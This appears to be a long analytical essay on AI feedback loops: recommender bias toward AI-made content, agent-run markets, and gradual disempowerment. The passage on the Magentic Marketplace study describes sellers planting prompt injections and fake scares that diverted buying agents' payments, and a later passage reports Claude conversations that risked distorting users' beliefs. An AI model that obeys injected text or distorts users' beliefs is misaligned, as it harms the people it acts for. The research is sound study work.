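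A preference for AI-made items could compound in the same way. Suppose the ratio of AI-made to human-made videos that a recommender shows is 10% higher than the ratio in past views. If viewers are equally likely to watch either kind, the ratio of views grows by 10% each time the recommender is retrained. A feed that starts with 10% AI-made videos would have 22% after ten rounds of retraining, 43% after twenty and 83% after forty.

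Viewers can prevent this, but only if they respond differently to AI-made and human-made videos. If they watch an AI-made video 9% less often when it appears, they cancel out the recommender's bias and the AI-made share stays at 10%. If they watch it 20% less often, the share falls to about 3% after ten rounds. The outcome therefore depends on whether recommenders are biased toward AI-made videos and whether viewers tend to avoid them.

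*Source Echo Chamber* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that the source bias found in some search systems also affects recommenders. Its experiments on three datasets covered periods when human content dominates, when human and AI content coexist, and when AI content dominates. The bias grew as AI content entered first the pool of content, then users' histories, then the training data.

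The items were Amazon products in categories such as beauty and sports. A language model rewrote each description without changing its meaning. Zhou and colleagues found that two widely used recommenders, BERT4Rec and SASRec, ranked the rewrites higher. Text from ChatGPT produced less bias than text from Llama or Mistral. After 20 rounds of the loop, once AI content dominated, the recommendations were also less accurate. Zhou and colleagues reduced the bias by training the recommender to represent both versions of a description in nearly the same way.

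This mechanism is real, but the experiment tested it on product descriptions, which are very different from a feed of videos. The experiment also used 2024 models, and because it simulated the loop, it couldn't show how shoppers would react as their recommendations changed. As in search, the bias may also depend on how developers train the system.

Some evidence extends the bias beyond text. Xion and Nejdl cite experiments by Xu and colleagues, who found that systems matching images to a written query favored AI-generated images, and by Gao and colleagues, who found a similar bias toward AI-generated videos. Both concern search, where the user types a request. A feed relies more on what people have watched, which could either weaken the bias or carry it back into training.

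Newer simulations give more mixed results. *EchoTrace* (2026) compared several ways of using language models in a recommender. Two methods used a model to generate training data for the recommender, and both increased popularity bias on all three datasets. In a third, the model recommended items directly, and popularity bias stayed the same or fell slightly. However, the measured rate of hallucinated recommendations ranged from 4% to 13%, and items that don't exist can account for some of a list's apparent variety.

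*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) used a closed loop to compare traditional recommenders, which score a list of existing items, with generative ones, which produce a code for the next item. Language models with personas and memories played the users. Simulated users make it easy to run the loop for many rounds, which would be difficult and possibly unethical with real people. But if language models choose differently from people, the simulation will misrepresent the reactions that determine whether a bias compounds.

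Remedies for bias are even less well tested. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review, notes that researchers evaluate most of them on a single round of training and testing. A remedy that looks adequate after one round might leave a 2% preference, which would compound over a hundred rounds.

### Whether people react differently to machine-made work

Surveys suggest that many people don't want AI-made music, or at least want to know when they are hearing it. Deezer commissioned the polling company Ipsos to question 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. About 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 52% didn't want it in the main charts. Among streaming users, 45% wanted to filter it out.

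People can act on such a preference only if they can recognise AI music. In the same survey, participants heard two AI-generated songs and one human-made song, and 97% couldn't tell the difference. If passing required judging all three songs correctly, random guessing would give a pass rate of 12.5%, yet only 3% passed. The songs may have misled listeners, either because the AI tracks sounded unusually human or because the human track sounded artificial. Three songs are far too few to show how well people recognise AI music in general.

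Even so, the survey fits the idea that most listeners won't notice AI music without a label. In the example above, they would then watch or listen to both kinds of work about equally, and even a small preference in the recommender would compound. Labels could restore the difference in how much people play each kind, though what people tell a pollster may not predict whether they skip a catchy song. Deezer could test this by showing labels to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half skips the same tracks.

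### Auditing video feeds

Outside researchers can't simply ask a short-video platform what share of its feed is AI-made. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), researchers instead examined search results on TikTok and Instagram during June 2025. They took the top 30 results for 13 hashtags, such as #trump, #pope and #health, in Spain, Germany and Poland, and judged by hand whether each was partly or wholly AI-generated. They also analysed 153 accounts that produced such material at scale.

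Hand labelling probably misses the most convincing AI-made videos. Including partly AI-made videos also puts a person's video with an AI-made background in the same category as one that no person filmed. More importantly, these videos came from hashtag searches, and the platform may choose quite different ones for somebody scrolling through a feed.

Researchers need sock-puppet accounts to audit the feed itself, and they run these accounts with bots. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) gave each bot an interest in gaming, food or both, and had it watch about 500 videos a day for several days. To keep TikTok from recognising the bots, the team used software that hid signs of automation, connected through American servers, and varied the length of sessions. Anyone who wants to sell fake views can do the same, and until TikTok detects such a bot, its recommender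 learns from views that don't come from people.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) adds account cloning, in which researchers run one sock puppet for a while and then copy it. The copies start with the same history, so researchers can apply a different feed control to each and compare what TikTok shows them. This comparison can test users' complaints that the "Not Interested" button doesn't stop unwanted videos.

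Cloning would also allow a fairly direct test of decoupling. One copy could watch AI-made videos to the end while the other skipped them all. If both feeds still had the same share of AI-made videos a week later, viewers' preferences would not be affecting that share. If the feeds diverged within an hour, the feed would be tightly coupled to what viewers do, however many AI-made videos it contained.

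A single audit wouldn't settle the matter for long, because platforms change their recommenders often. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings quickly went out of date.

### What the video platforms changed

The large platforms have been both promoting and restricting AI-made video. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes how YouTube built Google's video generator Veo 3 into Shorts, its short-video service, to make videos easier to create. TikTok expanded its payments to creators into a programme based mainly on virality, which as of August 2026 required 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. Instagram allowed AI influencers, invented people who advertise products for brands, to work alongside human ones.

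TikTok extended its automatic labelling of AI-made content and partnered with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a standard for recording how a file was made. Pinterest introduced filters for AI-made images. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named "managing AI slop" a priority for 2026.

These policies may be compatible, since a platform can want people to make videos with AI while trying to limit the ones that viewers dislike. But labels and filters don't change creators' incentives to seek views. Paying by the view rewards whatever gets views, and AI makes it cheap to try a thousand videos and keep the one that works. A threshold of 100,000 views also gives a creator with 90,000 a reason to buy the other 10,000.

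### How far human attention keeps a feed tied to people

One objection to worries about AI-made feeds is that people still watch them. If viewers stop watching a kind of video, a recommender that learns from them will stop showing it, and creators who want views will make something else. On this account, a feed of entirely machine-made videos could still match what people want very closely.

Deezer's figures partly support the objection. Uploaders have supplied enormous quantities of AI music, and people have shown little interest in it. But Deezer did not recommend these tracks, so its listeners did not encounter them the way viewers encounter videos in a feed.

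The objection also assumes that the views come from people. Suppose an AI-made song gets 1,000 plays, of which 850 are automated, as in Deezer's worst case. If half its human listeners lose interest, the count falls only to 925, which would have little effect on a recommender trained on those plays. Bots can sustain a song this way without being a majority across the service, because they need only outnumber people on particular items. The fake accounts that liked Facebook's shrimp pictures could have had a similar effect. The size of this problem on video platforms is unclear, because platforms can discount the fake views they detect, and those they miss look human.

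Genuine views are a better signal, but they don't always show what people would choose on reflection. Someone may watch a strange video to the end because it is hard to look away, then regret it. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical study, describes how a viewer who keeps being shown objectionable videos may come to seek them out and like them, so that the feed matches the viewer's tastes partly because it has changed them.

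This isn't decoupling, because the feed would still change if viewers behaved differently. But it follows their moment-to-moment behaviour, and their judgment about how to spend an evening may have almost no influence on it. Controls that people use deliberately, such as Deezer's planned switch or a "Not Interested" button that works, let that judgment affect the feed.

Attention is an even poorer guide to facts. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* mentions AI-generated images that promoted dubious health supplements. Views of such an advertisement show whether people found it worth watching, and sales show whether they believed it. Both would be much the same whether or not the supplement worked, at least until enough buyers noticed that it didn't and complained.

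## AI agents that buy from and sell to each other

A purchase is usually better evidence of what someone wants than a view, because it costs money. But when an agent picks the product, the sale also reflects the agent's habits. If another agent wrote the description and made the offer, the habits of both agents may determine the sale.

### How two agents make a sale

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents complete a sale in steps. An invented customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches for restaurants and gets a list with short descriptions. It messages some of them to ask about anything the descriptions leave out. Each restaurant's agent checks its menu, answers, and sends a proposal with items, quantities and prices. Alice's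 agent accepts a proposal by paying for it. In a simpler sale, the seller has no agent, and the buyer's agent only reads a description that a language model wrote.

In the simulation, Alice can express her wishes only in her opening request. A real customer could also approve the order before paying, send the food back, or eat elsewhere next time, and a real owner decides what to cook and what to charge. But nobody has to step in between the request and the payment, and if nobody does, a wish that Alice forgot to mention can't affect the choice.

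People still rarely buy through AI agents. Neely's *The first agent payment was a pizza* (2026) reports that in one week around Halloween 2026, outside agents ordered four Uber rides and about 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of roughly 320 million rides and orders. Osmonbekov's *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (2026) reports negligible use at DoorDash and Airbnb too. But AI Founders' *AI agenti objednali za týden čtyři jízdy Uberem z 320 milionů* (2026) cites a study in which agents completed 1.52% of American online orders, nearly 10,000 times Uber's share. Groceries led, and AI Founders suggests that customers delegate tedious shopping but not purchases that already take one tap in an app. That is plausible, but a gap this large probably also reflects different definitions of an agent's order.

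Who owns the agent also matters. In a 2026 trial, an AI agent made its first UK purchase by cardless bank payment, buying nine mini pizzas. Neely points out that the agent belonged to the seller, Papa Johns, and shaped the options the customer saw. Neely expects sellers' and banks' agents to spread first, partly because customers take on the risk of using their own. Under Citi's terms, for example, customers who give an outside agent access to their account bear the losses even if someone hacks them.

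### Do models prefer model-written descriptions?

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model choosing on someone's behalf favours text written by a model. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote their own versions.

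For the products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote new descriptions from that list and the product's title. For the papers, the models read the full text without its abstract and tried to write an abstract of the same length as the original. For the films, they had only the title and year, so their summaries may have differed from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

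The same five models then chose between the two versions of each item, seeing every pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced similar choices without knowing who had written each version. AI–AI bias is the tendency of models to choose model-written text more often than people do.

| Item | Model that wrote the text | People choosing the model's version | Models choosing the model's version |
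|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is huge for products, moderate for papers, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 summarised.

Some of the product gap may come from how the team counted people's "no preference" answers. In the study's earlier version, Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI AI Bias* (2024), the human judges of GPT-3.5's product descriptions chose the model's text 94 times, the human text 185 times and neither 42 times. The 29% in the table matches 94 out of all 321 answers, so it probably counts ties against the model. Without the ties it would be 34%, which still leaves a gap of 32 points.

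A model's tendency to pick whichever option comes first can hide its other preferences. Suppose a model picks the first option 80% of the time and picks the model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. If each pair is shown in both orders, the model will choose the model-written text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time.

The more important limitation is that the prompt told models to choose even if the products seemed identical. The 89% therefore measures how models break ties, not how much extra a model would let its client pay for a kettle with a nicer description. A $10 price difference might outweigh the style.

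In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that nobody had told the models who wrote each text, so they may have been responding to style rather than authorship. Yu also suspected that some of the human texts were less polished, and asked whether a preference for effective communication should count as prejudice.

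In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that professionals often write shop descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. They had also used human judges to allow for differences in quality, because people should have preferred the models' prose too if it was better for human purposes. They accepted that style might be the cause, but argued that treating prose style as evidence about a product is still a mistake and harms the same people.

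The reply is convincing for products, where people preferred the human text. It is weaker for papers and films, where people often liked the models' versions too and the gap was at most 17 points. Six judges are too few to measure a gap of that size well.

### One shared taste

If each model favoured its own prose, a seller would need a different description for every model that might do the buying. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for such a preference in 21,828 of the original choices. For each kind of item, the results fill a five-by-five grid, with the models as writers on one side and as choosers on the other. In five of the 25 cells, a model judges its own text. Each writer and each chooser appears once in those five cells and four times in the other 20, so a writer that every model likes raises both averages equally. The premium for a model's own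 text is therefore

premium = average of the 5 own-text cells − average of the 20 others.

For products, the premium is 78.8% − 77.5%, or 1.3 percentage points. It is −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three it is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also tried all 120 ways of assigning each writer a chooser as its own, and 17 of them gave a premium at least this large, so chance could easily explain the result. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points, but it provides little evidence about premiums of three points or less.

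What the models do share is a liking for model-written text in general. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. (Druck and Smith found that a model cited its own pages far more often than others, but those pages also summarised everything else it was reading.)

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and warns readers that the answer matters to its business. The counts are public, so anyone can redo the calculation. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, but Żatuchin cites newer work by Wu, Zhong, Kim and Xiong. They found that 79% to 84% of the rules describing which web pages AI search engines prefer were the same for Gemini, GPT and Claude.

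Laurito and colleagues' result could mean that sellers who write without AI lose sales for reasons unrelated to the product. If two shops sell the same kettle at the same price and only one has GPT-4 describe it, people would choose the human-written listing 64% of the time, but models would choose it only 11% of the time. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of avoiding this a "gate tax". Because the models share a preference for AI-written text, the shop can't escape by finding buyers who use a different model. But one AI rewrite should work for all of them, whereas sellers would have had to pay for several models if each model strongly preferred its own writing. Free chatbots now write at least as well as GPT-4 did, so the tax may be small in money, but the burden is greater for someone who can't use AI or wants to sell in their own words.

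If every shop has a model rewrite its listings, the bias no longer favours any of them. Copywriters lose work, but the shops keep their customers. AI has then replaced human writing without decoupling the listings from reality, provided the descriptions still change when the products do. Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative outcome, in which only AI-run firms have access to the best models and their agents gradually trade with one another instead of with people. This would require human sellers to lack the tools, which most of them currently have.

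### What a simulated market rewards

Negotiating agents have other habits that affect who gets the sale. Bansal and colleagues filled their market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, all invented. They scored each purchase as

customer's gain = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. If flautas cost $10 on average, a $9 plate at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating gives Alice a gain of $11. An $8 plate at a restaurant with no music gives her a loss of $8.

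With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models did better than an agent that bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But the agents made worse choices from longer lists. Going from three search results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

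A business's place in the search results made little difference to the stronger models, but the order in which proposals arrived mattered a great deal. Agents accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 choosing among contractors.

Taking the first proposal did the customer no harm if the proposals were equally good, as the businesses were in the test of search position. But an agent that stops at the first acceptable offer can miss better ones, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain the losses with longer lists. A restaurant selling to such agents would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food, so its sales would depend less on what diners want.

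The researchers also tested whether sellers could manipulate the agents by filling their descriptions with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injections (text disguised as an instruction to the model). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though an aggressive injection about an E. coli outbreak at rival restaurants had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business.

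The simulation didn't model anyone eating the food, and it had no refunds, reviews or returning customers. Its agents also didn't learn from earlier orders. It therefore can't show how quickly complaints would put a restaurant with a fake award out of business.

### Real goods and an unwanted snowboard

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real people and goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent then traded for each employee for a week on the company's messaging system, with a budget of $100. The agents wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. The employees rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46%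 said they would pay for such a service.

Wishes expressed in the interview did affect the trades. One employee got the negotiator he or she asked for, which talked like a cowboy down on his luck. But someone else's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had evidently matched his taste without accounting for the fact that he had no use for a second one. Asking him before paying would have prevented the mistake, and Anthropic notes that real agents shouldn't work without such checks.

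The company also ran three other versions of the market in parallel, in which no goods were exchanged. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Across the four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People didn't notice the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in those two versions, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

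Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. The trial had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. If the result holds up, a person's choice of model affects the price more than their instructions do, and people who can't tell that their agent is doing badly won't correct it. The participants were friendly colleagues selling things they wanted to get rid of, so the trial is weak evidence of how agents would treat customers of a company with more to gain.

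### How permeable an agent economy is

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked markets in which agents trade with one another. The permeability of a sandbox economy is the extent to which events inside it affect the outside world and vice versa. Agents in a fully permeable one are taking part in the ordinary economy, but a sandbox economy is useless if nothing can cross its boundary. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone planning it. No single company can choose how permeable it will be, because that depends on what everybody does.

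One of their examples is a holiday booking, though the figures here are invented. Two flats are free for the same week at $700 each, one on the beach and one inland. Ana would pay up to $900 for the beach flat and $750 for the inland one, while Ben would pay up to $1,000 and $700. Both of their agents ask for the beach flat. Taking the inland flat instead would leave Ana $150 worse off and Ben $300 worse off, so both benefit if Ben pays Ana an amount between those two to give up the beach flat. Their agents agree on 200 credits in a currency that only agents use, each nominally worth a dollar, and Ana's agent can spend them on her other requests.

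If agents can freely exchange credits for dollars, problems in the agents' market can easily harm people. A fault that made Ben's agent offer 20,000 credits could empty his bank account. Tomašev and colleagues worry about something like the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. If agents can't exchange credits for dollars, Ben would lose only his credits from the same fault. Ana could still lose out, because she gave up the beach for credits that might become worthless.

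Permeability covers influence in both directions, but decoupling depends only on whether human reality can influence the market. Suppose Ana breaks her ankle and no longer cares about the beach. If she tells her agent, it can give up the beach for almost nothing in return, which changes the bargain. If the agent still uses her preferences from last summer, the bargain stays the same, whether or not credits convert into dollars. A separate currency can therefore protect people from a crash without decoupling the market from what they want, and a market that uses ordinary money can still be decoupled from it.

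Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate faster and faster, much as trading programs came to do on stock exchanges. Ana can't approve a thousand deals a second, so she would have to rely on general instructions and spending limits. She could keep a veto over the few decisions that matter most, such as the final booking.

### When firms' agents trade with other firms' agents

Ana and Ben know whether they enjoyed their holidays, but an agent that buys data for another company's agent may be many steps from anybody who could tell good data from bad. Some trade of this kind already happens through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services with cryptocurrency. A developer puts money into an agent's wallet, and the agent buys computing power, data or code tools without asking for approval each time. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that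 x402 payments on one blockchain totalled about 1,500 in mid-2025 and had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026.

More than 87% of those payments were for less than ten cents. Across three blockchains, TRM Labs, a company that analyses blockchain data, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments, an average of 26 cents each. TRM Labs also asks how many of these payments came from agents and how many from ordinary automation. The count is also easy to inflate, since a person can repeatedly pay themselves a cent at almost no cost.

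Payment companies are preparing for more transactions between AI agents. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) describes a service for such transactions. Roberts's *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026) reports that Mastercard's head of product calls the arrival of personal agents a "turning point". Mastercard earns money from payments, so its optimism is unsurprising.

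A natural argument for why such markets will stay tied to human wants is that the money has to come from somewhere. A simple calculation shows how far that goes. Suppose people pay agent-run firms $100 a month. The firms spend a share s of everything they receive on one another's services, and the rest leaves as wages, profits, taxes and electricity bills. Trade among the firms then settles at

100s + 100s² + 100s³ + … = 100s/(1 − s) dollars a month.

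If people stop paying, this trade shrinks by a factor of s each month.

| Share spent on other firms, s | Monthly trade among firms | Left ten months after people stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | $400 | 11% |
| 0.99 | $9,900 | 90% |
| 1 | grows without limit | 100% |

At s = 0.8, four fifths of all sales are between firms' agents, but the whole system still depends on human customers. So a market isn't necessarily decoupled just because its agents trade mainly with each other. Human firms have long traded this way, and a steel mill can depend on car buyers without ever selling a car. It is hard to imagine s reaching exactly 1 while owners want profits and electricity has to be paid for.

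But the calculation covers only how much firms trade, not what they buy. If a booking firm's agent spends five cents on useless data for every $700 holiday, Ana won't notice, and the firm may not either. Competition discourages waste when it is large enough to affect prices or quality. When the waste is smaller, an agent can keep buying from whichever supplier answers first or has the most model-friendly description. Developers do keep refilling their agents' wallets. About 90% of the active wallets that Grigera Naón's source examined received another deposit within 30 days. This suggests that developers value the agents' work overall, but not that they wanted each purchase.

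Investors who expect human demand later can also supply the $100 a month in place of customers. Firms' agents can then trade for years without meeting any human demand. The trade still depends on human input, in the form of investors' beliefs, but those beliefs may have little to do with what anyone wants to buy.

Agents might also trade for purposes that people didn't give them. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents with limited resources needed energy to keep operating, and they began to produce and exchange things without any economic instructions. This shows that trade can start without a human customer, but not that agents develop wants of their own, because the experimenters created the need for energy and the agents may have learned about trade from human writing. Outside a simulation, an agent that had to pay for its own computing would need to earn enough from buyers to keep running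 without its developer's deposits. If those buyers were agents in the same position, the group would still need money from outside to pay for electricity.

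## When a loop closes and what keeps it open

The seven cases differ mainly in where people still influence the loop. In the table, an outside check is anything outside the loop that can correct it.

| Case | Producer | Selector | Consumer | Payer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text and traffic | Site owners with language models, human writers | Search engines, feeds, links | People, crawlers, assistants | Advertisers, customers, buyers of links | Visitors who complain or don't return |
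| AI search | People and models whose pages it retrieves | Retriever, ranker, answering model | People, including those who republish answers | Users, advertisers, AI companies | New human-written pages, corrections |
| Training on model output | Earlier models, people | Developers' filters | The next model | Developers | Proof checkers, software tests, human raters |
| Chatbots in conversation | Two chatbots | Nobody | The other chatbot | Whoever runs them | None in the experiments |
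| Moltbook | Agents, scripts, owners | Feed and votes | Agents, human spectators | Owners, the site's operator | Owners' messages, the site's instructions |
| Music and video | People, AI tools | Recommenders | People and bots | Subscribers, advertisers | Skipping, fraud detection |
| Markets of agents | Sellers and their agents | Search, buyers' agents | People, other firms' agents | Customers, developers, investors | Delivery, complaints, repeat custom |

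Someone pays for every loop in the table, so none runs entirely without people. But the payer is often not the consumer, and many of the checks work only if someone notices a problem.

### Six conditions and how they combine

Six conditions recur across the cases: machines select what gets used, machines make up part of the audience, rewards don't depend on human use, output is easy to produce, its origin is hard to see, and corrections arrive slowly. No case suggests that any one of these is enough to close a loop.

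A loop closes only if machines produce something different because of what they read. It isn't enough for output to be easy to produce. Deezer receives huge numbers of AI-made tracks, but they get few plays. Having a machine audience isn't enough either, since the agents on Moltbook mostly didn't engage with what the others wrote.

A loop can close without machine selection. The two chatbots in a laboratory conversation each read everything the other writes, and their loop is the most completely closed of the seven. Selection matters in loops that still receive some human input, because it determines how much of that input gets used.

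Michael Smith's streaming fraud combined a machine audience with rewards that didn't depend on human use. AI search, by contrast, has a mostly human audience, but machines select the sources, the sources rarely show who wrote them, and a reader who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain.

Slow correction is worst where an error changes the facts that would have exposed it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. If buyers and sellers rely on a prediction, the price moves towards it, so the algorithm looks accurate partly because people believed it. The algorithm then uses that price to make its next prediction.

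Kolt and colleagues also point out that AI systems with few connections to anything else probably pose less severe risks. Two chatbots exchanging emoji, for example, harm nobody. A loop is worrying when it takes in little from people but still affects what they read, buy or believe.

### Why the pool share misleads

Only the pages that machines select feed the next round, whereas estimates of how much of the web is machine-written cover the whole pool. In Yu and colleagues' search experiment, people had written a third of the final pool but only 13% of the pages that the model cited when BM25 ranked the results. In the illustrative model introduced at the start, the distance from human reality settles at d = b(1 − g)/g, where g is the human share of input and b is the error that machines add in each round. The table applies this formula to the experiment's final round, using three measures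 of g.

| Where g is measured | Digests of human pages, BM25 | Digests, language-model ranker | False clickbait, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 33%, so 2.0b | 33%, so 2.0b | 33%, so 2.0b |
| Top ten results | 19%, so 4.2b | 20%, so 4.0b | 81%, so 0.2b |
| Citations | 13%, so 6.7b | 18%, so 4.5b | 99.5%, so 0.005b |

The distance is 2b with a human pool share of one third, and about 6.7b with a human citation share of 13%. With the smaller share, a loop would also take about five rounds to move halfway towards a change on the human side, compared with about two with the larger share. These figures are only arithmetic. The experiment couldn't have measured such drift, because the machine-written digests always drew on the original human pages and never on the model's earlier answers.

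The clickbait column starts from the same pool and ends near zero, because the answering model hardly ever cited those pages. False pages presumably have a larger b, but even if it were a hundred times larger, the distance would be only half the b used in the other columns. A pool that is one third human can therefore lead to very different outcomes.

*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) did measure drift, tracking how far the output of each of eight language models sharing a pool of text moved from its starting point over several generations. After five generations, a pool with a quarter human text had 64% as much drift as a pool with none, and a half-human pool had 47% as much. The illustrative model predicts 46% and 19%, so human text reduced drift less than predicted. But without human text, drift nearly stopped growing after seven generations, whereas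 in the illustrative model it grows forever. The comparison is rough because the study measured distance differently.

The formula works better when human input is plentiful. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves that when models train on one another's output and the share of real data stays above a threshold, synthetic data changes how well the models match people's preferences at most in proportion to its share. Similarly, d can't exceed 2b(1 − g) as long as g is at least 0.5, but d climbs steeply as g falls below that.

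*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses another toy model, in which the human share of training data falls over time, and concludes that models will inevitably move away from human behaviour unless synthetic data imitates it perfectly. The direction is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how low the share falls. A fall from a half to a third adds b to the resting distance, while a fall from a tenth to a hundredth adds 90b.

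Counting human contributions can also overstate g. Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that some people hired to label training data pass the work to AI models. A developer who counted labellers would therefore record some AI-generated labels as human input.

### Does culture follow people because it needs them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument about culture, which it defines to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. It treats these as variants that compete to spread. Until now a variant could spread only through people, who had to make it, pass it on and choose it over others. This favoured variants that helped their adopters, such as useful recipes. It also limited the harm from the rest, because a belief that ruined a community lost the people who held it. People also steer culture deliberately, for example through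 schools and criticism.

AI could take over all three roles. Selection would then favour variants that AI systems can easily process and transmit, and new ones might spread faster than people could learn to resist them. This doesn't require anyone to plan it or any AI system to seek power. People adopt AI because it is cheaper or better at a particular job, and culture gradually stops depending on people.

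Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, behaves in a similar way. This shows a machine persona reaching later models, but it was people who spread it, because they found Sydney fascinating. Developers have also learned to correct for this by suppressing the persona.

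Culture also shapes what people want, so people may not notice when it shifts. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people notice when they can't find work or their votes stop mattering, but experience a change in their own values as wanting something different. If so, boycotts and elections may fail to correct the shift, because both require people to object.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop of this kind. A generative model retrains on the outputs that users prefer, while users' preferences drift towards what the model produces. A simpler version shows why the result could look healthy. Suppose that in each round the model's outputs move 10% of the way towards what people want, and people's tastes move 30% of the way towards those outputs. After ten rounds less than 1% of the gap is left, so a survey would find people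 satisfied, even though three quarters of the movement was in their own tastes.

Strictly speaking, that loop isn't decoupled, since the machines would still respond if people's wants changed for some other reason. But people's satisfaction no longer shows whether the machines adapted to them or they adapted to the machines. To find out, one would have to compare what users want with what people who hadn't used the system want, or with what the users themselves wanted before.

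*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort individual users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

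The ratings fit the claim that such changes make themselves hard to notice. They also suggest that a model trained on approval could learn to cause more of these changes. But some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me", so people do sometimes notice. The study can't show that a whole culture is changing. Two of its authors helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and two work for Anthropic, so their interests differ.

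### Money, instructions and facts

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that AI may produce most culture but expects people to control demand, because they will still have the money. He predicts that people who consume culture that harms them will visibly do badly, others will copy those who flourish, and the harmful culture will lose its audience.

In the forum thread *Also very rough response*, Jan Kulveit argues that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes demand. Davidson replies that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. Another participant objects that people already run clickbait businesses, and companies would compete to have their AI systems produce the most effective clickbait.

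Deezer's figures support Davidson's view, because a large supply of AI music hasn't created much demand for it, although the service helped by not recommending it. Smith's fraud is evidence against that view, because part of what subscribers paid went to songs they never played. Paying gives people influence only if their money goes to what they use.

People can also leave, as many owners of Moltbook agents apparently did when the novelty wore off. Leaving solves boredom, but it doesn't help a tourist who wrongly believes that a museum is closed.

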